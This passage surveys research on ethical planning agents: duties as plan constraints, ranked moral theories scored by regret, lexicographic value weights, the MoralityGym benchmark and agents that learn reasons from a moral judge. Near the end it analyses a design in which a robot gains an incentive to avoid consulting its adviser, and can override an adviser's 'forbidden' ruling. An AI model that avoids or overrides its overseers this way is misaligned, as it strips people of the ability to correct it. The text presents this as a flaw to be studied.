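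Their point about explanation is harder to answer. An agent with a single reward can justify a choice only by reporting that it maximised that reward. A designer could add a bit that records the missed dinner and a small reward for apologising, and the robot would apologise to the friend, but no one could learn from the reward why the robot owed her an apology.

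## Duties, rankings and reasons in place of one reward

Instead of turning duties into scores, researchers have built agents that treat duties as limits on a plan, rank theories or values by priority, or reason from facts to obligations. These agents still plan in steps, but most have no credences, so they handle moral doubt and advice very differently from an agent in a POMDP.

### Duties as limits on the plan

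Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, use the reward function only for the task. A separate moral principle, ρ, labels each policy π as moral or immoral. The agent then has to

maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π),

where V(π) is the expected total task reward. To solve this, the planner works with μ(s, a), the discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. A ban on entering a forbidden state f becomes the condition

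T(f | s, a) × μ(s, a) = 0 for every s and a,

so the agent never takes an action that could lead to f. The condition is linear, and a standard linear-programming solver can find the best policy that meets it.

Svegliato and colleagues write three principles in this form, each a simplified version of a moral theory. Divine command theory becomes a list of forbidden states. A theory of several duties that can conflict becomes a limit on the total expected penalty for neglecting them. Virtue ethics becomes a rule that the agent may do only what a moral exemplar has done in the same state.

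They tested the principles on a simulated car that could drive at the speed limit or 10 miles per hour below or above it, in light or heavy pedestrian traffic. The table gives the "price of morality" on three trips, which is the percentage of task value the car lost by complying with the principles.

| Principle and setting | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: speeding | 14.6 | 15.3 | 20.1 |
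| Forbidden: speeding, and normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.1 | 22.4 | 27.9 |
| Duties, penalty limit of 3 | 16.1 | 16.5 | 24.3 |
| Duties, penalty limit of 9 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 18.9 |
| Exemplar: cautious driving | 21.1 | 22.4 | 27.9 |
| Exemplar: cautious driving, and routes that avoid highways and crowded places | 40.9 | 94.4 | 30.3 |

The last row is odd. If the car may do anything that some exemplar has done, more examples should give it more choice and reduce the loss from following them. Presumably the car had to satisfy both sets of examples at once.

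In a user study, seven experts in planning and robotics programmed the car to break a speed rule at most once per trip on average, and never to speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. When they stated the rule as a duty, they took 24 minutes on average, and every resulting policy was the fastest that complied. When they changed the reward function instead, they took 45 minutes, and most of the policies either broke the rule or were needlessly slow. The study was small, but the result makes sense, because a penalty, unlike a limit, has to be large enough to deter the agent. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* notes that some other methods cannot guarantee that an agent respects its principles when breaking them brings much more reward.

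Limits on plans can also express kinds of fairness that a weighted sum cannot. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, by Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, bases one such limit on John Rawls's veil of ignorance. A car merging into a lane may choose a plan only if its value to the car is within a fixed distance of the value that any other driver could expect in an equivalent position. The car therefore needs a model of every other driver, which takes a lot of computation.

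Sometimes no policy satisfies every rule. Suppose the women's refuge forbids its robot to lie and requires it to keep the chance of an attack below 10 per cent. Lying breaks the first rule, while refusing to answer and telling the truth both make an attack too likely to satisfy the second. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable. The planner returns no policy, and they advise the developers to reconsider the system's moral implications and perhaps change its model or rules. That is good advice before the robot starts work, but a robot already facing the man at the desk needs a fallback.

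The approach does not use credences. Where stakeholders disagree, Svegliato and colleagues suggest requiring the agent to satisfy all their principles together. A principle that almost nobody believes then restricts the agent as much as one that everybody accepts, and each added principle makes it more likely that no policy satisfies them all. Developers can respond to advice by adding a forbidden state or an example, but the agent has no rule for how much weight to give the advice.

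### Ranked theories and foreseeable regret

In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) designed an agent that can always choose an action, even if every option is wrong according to some theory. Their Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process replaces the reward function with several moral theories, each with its own way of evaluating events, which could be a number for utilitarianism or a yes or no for a ban on theft. Stakeholders rank the theories and may leave some tied, either because they have no preference or because they are morally uncertain.

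The agent settles ties with hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. It goes through each possible outcome of a decision and checks whether there would be grounds for regret, given what was known at the time. In Kolker and colleagues' example, a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. The company would have grounds to regret making the beauty product, because it missed the chance to save lives, but not to regret choosing the research, even if it failed, because the risk was worth taking.

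Their main case is the Lost Insulin. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own, and his next delivery is two hours away. His neighbour Carla has some, but he does not have permission to take it. If he waits, he has a 40 per cent chance of surviving each hour, so his chance of surviving both is 0.4² = 0.16 and his chance of dying is 0.84. If each death scores −10, waiting has an expected utility of 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4.

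If he steals the insulin, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. The expected utility of stealing is

0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5.

Utilitarianism therefore favours stealing. The other theory in the example holds that any chance of breaking the law is wrong, so it favours waiting.

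An outcome is regrettable under a moral theory if another policy could have led to an outcome that the theory ranks higher, and that policy was already better by the theory's standards when Hal made his choice. If Hal waits, he dies with probability 0.84, and that outcome is regrettable under utilitarianism. If he waits and lives, the outcome is not regrettable under either theory. If he steals, the outcome is regrettable under the ban on theft with probability 1, however things turn out. The theft is never regrettable under utilitarianism, even if both of them die, because waiting looked worse at the time.

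The agent adds up these probabilities across theories and picks the policy with the lowest total. If a higher-ranked theory favours a policy, the agent disregards objections to that policy based on a lower-ranked theory. The totals below follow from Kolker and colleagues' definitions.

| Ranking | Regret if Hal waits | Regret if Hal steals | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theories tied | 0.84 | 1 | Wait |
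| Utilitarianism first | 0.84 | 0 | Steal |
| Ban on theft first | 0 | 1 | Wait |

Hal could also wait an hour and steal the insulin if he is still alive. With the theories tied, that plan totals 1.16, so waiting is still the best choice.

A tie favours the ban on theft. Stealing always has a regret of at least 1 and waiting never has more than 1, so stealing can't win outright. That would hold even if stealing were certain to save Hal and could not hurt Carla, or if a thousand people needed the insulin, because the method measures only the probability of regret, not its size. An agent that maximised expected choiceworthiness would consider the stakes, but its designers would have to put theft and death on the same scale. With equal credences, Hal should then steal if the theft scores better than −3.4, the difference between −8.4 and −5.

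Kolker and colleagues also ran a longer version with ten-minute steps, in which Hal's welfare and Carla's were separate theories. When the two ranked equally, the agent chose to steal, and its regret was 0.109. Adding the ban on theft raised the regret to 0.237, but the agent still chose to steal. That is probably because Hal has a 60 per cent chance of dying at each step without insulin, so he often dies before he can take any. When Carla's welfare ranked first, Hal had to stay at home, because no benefit to him could justify any risk to her.

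They also extend the model to agents with ordinary goals. Their agent acts as ethically as it can within a budget, whereas Svegliato and colleagues' agent does its task as well as its duties allow. Without a budget, an agent managing a company's investments might donate to charity until the company went bankrupt.

A ranking of moral theories limits learning because it can only place one theory above, below or level with another. Advice that would raise a credence from 0.5 to 0.6 must either leave the ranking unchanged or give one theory complete priority. Kolker and colleagues let stakeholders set the ranking and provide no rule for revising it. Their method also compares every possible course of events, whose number can grow exponentially, so they recommend it for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny.

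### Values in a fixed order

Designers can also give each value its own reward function and rank the values by importance. The agent maximises the most important value first, then uses each later value only to choose among policies that tie on all the more important ones. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) give an example with four actions and three values, where value 3 matters most, then value 1, then value 2.

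| Action | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Total with weights 10, 1, 100 | Total with weights 3, 1, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | −1 | −46 | 15 |
| B | 1 | −2 | 8 | 808 | 33 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 8 | 843 | 47 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 2 | 253 | 26 |

B and C tie on value 3, and C does better on value 1, so the agent should choose C. Either set of weights also favors C, so an ordinary agent with a single reward could learn to choose it.

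Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist for any order of values in any finite model. With two values, the reasoning is the same as for setting a large enough penalty for killing in a known environment. If π is the best policy according to the order and ρ does worse on the top value, the weight on that value must be greater than

(ρ's advantage on the lower value) / (π's advantage on the top value).

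A finite model has finitely many policies that never choose at random, so one of these ratios is the largest, and any weight above it is large enough. With more values, the designer combines the lower ones into a single weighted reward and repeats the argument.

This extended a result for one ethical objective that holds only if some policy can fully satisfy that objective (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*). *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), a journal article, presents the method for several values. In its example, a simulated car behaves differently depending on how its designers rank safety, comfort and reaching its destination.

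The guarantee covers only the environment for which the designers calculated the weights. In the 2023 version of the car example, safety came first, then comfort, then arrival. The algorithm gave arrival a weight of 1, comfort 0.75 and safety 0.55, so the most important value had the smallest weight. This worked because the car could reach its destination without hitting anyone or driving over bumps. If the only way through another street were to hit a pedestrian, the car would do it. Arriving earns 14 and hitting a pedestrian −10, so the weighted total would be 14 − 0.55 × 10 = 8.5, less a small penalty for each step. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues avoid weights in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* by using algorithms that maximise each reward in turn.

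A fixed order of values has moral drawbacks even when the agent follows it perfectly. The agent would still prefer B even if D scored 7.9 on value 3 and a million on each of the others. The order also cannot change with the circumstances.

The order also cannot represent moral uncertainty, and averaging the weights of two possible orders does not solve this. Suppose a designer has equal credence in the order above and in a rival order that puts value 1 first, then value 2, then value 3. Weights of 100, 10 and 1 represent the rival order and make A the best action. If the designer represents the original order with weights of 10, 1 and 100, C has the highest average total, at 640.5. With weights of 3, 1 and 4, D has the highest, at 279. Both sets of weights represent the original order equally well, so an arbitrary choice between them decides what the agent does. The same problem of units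 arises when an agent averages over moral theories.

Designers can revise the order quickly in response to advice, because only the last steps of the calculation depend on it. On a test problem with seven values and about 820,000 states, the first step, finding the policies that could be best under some set of weights, took nearly five hours. Choosing among those policies and calculating the weights then took about a hundredth of a second. The same test took six seconds with four values, so the first step quickly becomes impractical as designers add values.

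### How well agents learn a ranking

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests how well learning agents follow a strict ranking of norms, called a "morality chain". The benchmark has 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. In each, a robot earns task reward for reaching a goal, and its conduct is scored separately against the chain.

In one scenario, five people die if the robot does nothing, three die if it flips a switch, and one dies if it pushes that person onto the track. The relevant norms are to avoid harming anyone personally and to minimise deaths. Each action gets a score from 0 to 1 on each norm, and its overall score is a weighted average in which the higher-ranked norm counts 200 times as much as the lower. The formula gives the following scores.

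| Action | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

When personal harm is ranked first, letting two more people die lowers the score by only 0.002. An agent can therefore score almost perfectly and still allow deaths it could have prevented without breaking the higher-ranked norm.

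Rosen and colleagues compared four learners with an agent that acted at random. The standard learner, PPO, received only the task reward. PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO) were trained to keep the moral cost below a limit. Shaped PPO received a single reward, from which the designers subtracted a weighted moral cost. The table shows four of the 14 combinations of chain and scenario they report.

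| Scenario and top norm | Random | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | Shaped PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard switch; minimise human deaths | 0.297 | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.890 | 0.935 |
| Seven-way switch; minimise human deaths | 0.051 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.470 | 0.786 |
| Push or switch; avoid personal harm | 0.467 | 0.413 | 0.347 | 0.704 | 0.931 |
| Push, switch or self-sacrifice; avoid personal harm | 0.955 | 0.192 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.996 |

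Shaped PPO, which combined morality and the task in a single reward, followed the rankings best in all 14 combinations, while PPO-Lagrangian did worse than random behaviour in 13. This result fits the proof that suitable weights exist in any finite environment, but it does not show that the same weights would work elsewhere. An agent can also score well on a ban simply by rarely doing anything, so high scores such as the random agent's 0.955 are weak evidence that an agent follows it.

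Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict ranking cannot represent tragic dilemmas in which two norms have equal force. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Alignment via Boolean Task Algebras and Team Morality Chains*, Rosen (2026) plans to extend the chains to teams of agents, with the task reward ranked below every moral norm.

### Reasons and a moral judge

None of these agents could explain why one duty outranks another. Knoks and Slavkovik observe that if someone says they served a vegan lunch because it seemed the right thing to do, we may accept that, but we would expect a fuller explanation from a machine. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* describes an agent that learns reasons from a moral judge, which could be a group of people with a stake in the system.

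The agent has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. People sometimes stand on the bridge, and the agent may push them into the river by bumping into them. Others fall in by accident, and anyone in the water soon drowns unless the agent rescues them. The agent stores its moral knowledge as default rules, which it could learn. Each rule links a fact to an obligation but can give way to other rules.

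1. The agent starts with no rule about drowning and walks past someone in the water. The judge tells it that it should have rescued the person because the person was in the water. It adds the rule "if someone is in the water, rescue them".
2. It pushes someone off the bridge while delivering a package. The judge objects, and it adds the rule "if someone is on the bridge, do not push them off".
3. One person is drowning while another blocks the bridge, so the agent cannot obey both rules. If it waits, the judge may tell it that the rescue mattered more. It then gives the rescue rule priority.

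The next time this happens, the agent pushes the person off the bridge to reach the one who is drowning. It can report which fact created that duty, and it can apply the rule to any bridge where it detects the same facts. Separate parts of the system carry out the duties. One blocks moves that could push someone into the river, unless a stronger duty overrides the ban, and another, a trained network, performs rescues.

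This approach is the most open to testimony of the four, because the agent itself changes its rules when the judge corrects it. But it treats every correction as right. In the experiments the judge was a computer program with fixed rules, whereas a human judge would make mistakes. If a judge is wrong about priorities 10 per cent of the time and the agent always adopts the latest ruling, the agent will have the wrong priority 10 per cent of the time, however many rulings it hears. If it followed the majority of five independent rulings, it would be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

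The rules also leave out probabilities about ordinary facts, a limitation the work discusses. Suppose the agent has only a 10 per cent chance of reaching the drowning person in time, and whoever it pushes off the bridge has a 50 per cent chance of drowning. On average, pushing would save 0.1 lives and cause 0.5 deaths, but the agent would still push because the rescue rule has priority.

### What a question is worth

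An agent without moral credences cannot calculate the value of information, because it has no probabilities for the possible answers and no estimate of how much better it would do after hearing them. To illustrate with The Lost Insulin, suppose Hal gives equal credence to utilitarianism and the ban on theft, and theft scores −5 if the ban is correct. Waiting is worth 0.5 × (−8.4) = −4.2 and stealing is worth 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × (−5) = −5, so without advice he should wait.

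If he could phone an adviser who is never wrong, he would steal if she endorsed utilitarianism and wait if she endorsed the ban. That plan is worth 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 0 = −2.5, so the call is worth 1.7. If she needs an hour to answer, he has a 60 per cent chance of dying first. Under utilitarianism, waiting an hour and then stealing is worth

0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−5) = −8,

so the whole plan is worth −4 and her answer only 0.2. In Kolker and colleagues' model, asking her would be no different from waiting for an hour, because nothing she said could change the ranking.

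One hybrid would keep duties as limits but make the agent uncertain which duties are real. Svegliato and colleagues note that their method can use a POMDP, so the true duties could be part of the hidden state. Suppose a delivery robot may take a shortcut only if its credence that the shortcut is wrong is below 10 per cent. The shortcut earns 10 and the long route 6. If the robot's credence is 20 per cent, it has to take the long route. An adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time would say "allowed" with probability 0.74, which would lower the credence to about 3 per cent and permit the shortcut. Asking is therefore worth

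0.74 × 10 + 0.26 × 6 − 6 = 2.96.

The robot can do this without comparing the wrongness of the shortcut with the value of a delivery.

A serious flaw in this design is that it can give the robot a reason to avoid the adviser. If the robot's credence that the shortcut is wrong starts at 8 per cent, it is already allowed to take the shortcut. If it asked, the adviser would say "forbidden" with probability 0.164, which would raise the credence to 44 per cent and force the robot to take the long route. Asking would therefore lower its expected reward from 10 to about 9.3. Designers could remove the reason to avoid her by applying the limit to the plan as a whole, as Svegliato and colleagues do with their penalty limit. But the robot could then take the shortcut even after she said "forbidden", because the plan as a whole would still have only an 8 per cent chance of being wrong.

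Combining reasons with probabilities looks more promising. The bridge agent could give each possible priority a credence and treat the judge as a fallible adviser. If it began with even odds and the judge were right 90 per cent of the time, one ruling in favour of the rescue rule would raise its credence in that rule's priority to 0.9, and a contrary ruling would return it to 0.5. The agent could still give its reasons, and its credences would indicate when it was unsure of them. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* suggests, as future work, basing priorities on expected outcomes, which could stop the agent from pushing someone off the bridge for a rescue that is likely to fail. But to decide whether to wait for another ruling while someone is drowning, the agent would again need a common scale to weigh the wrong of pushing one person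 against the wrong of letting another drown.
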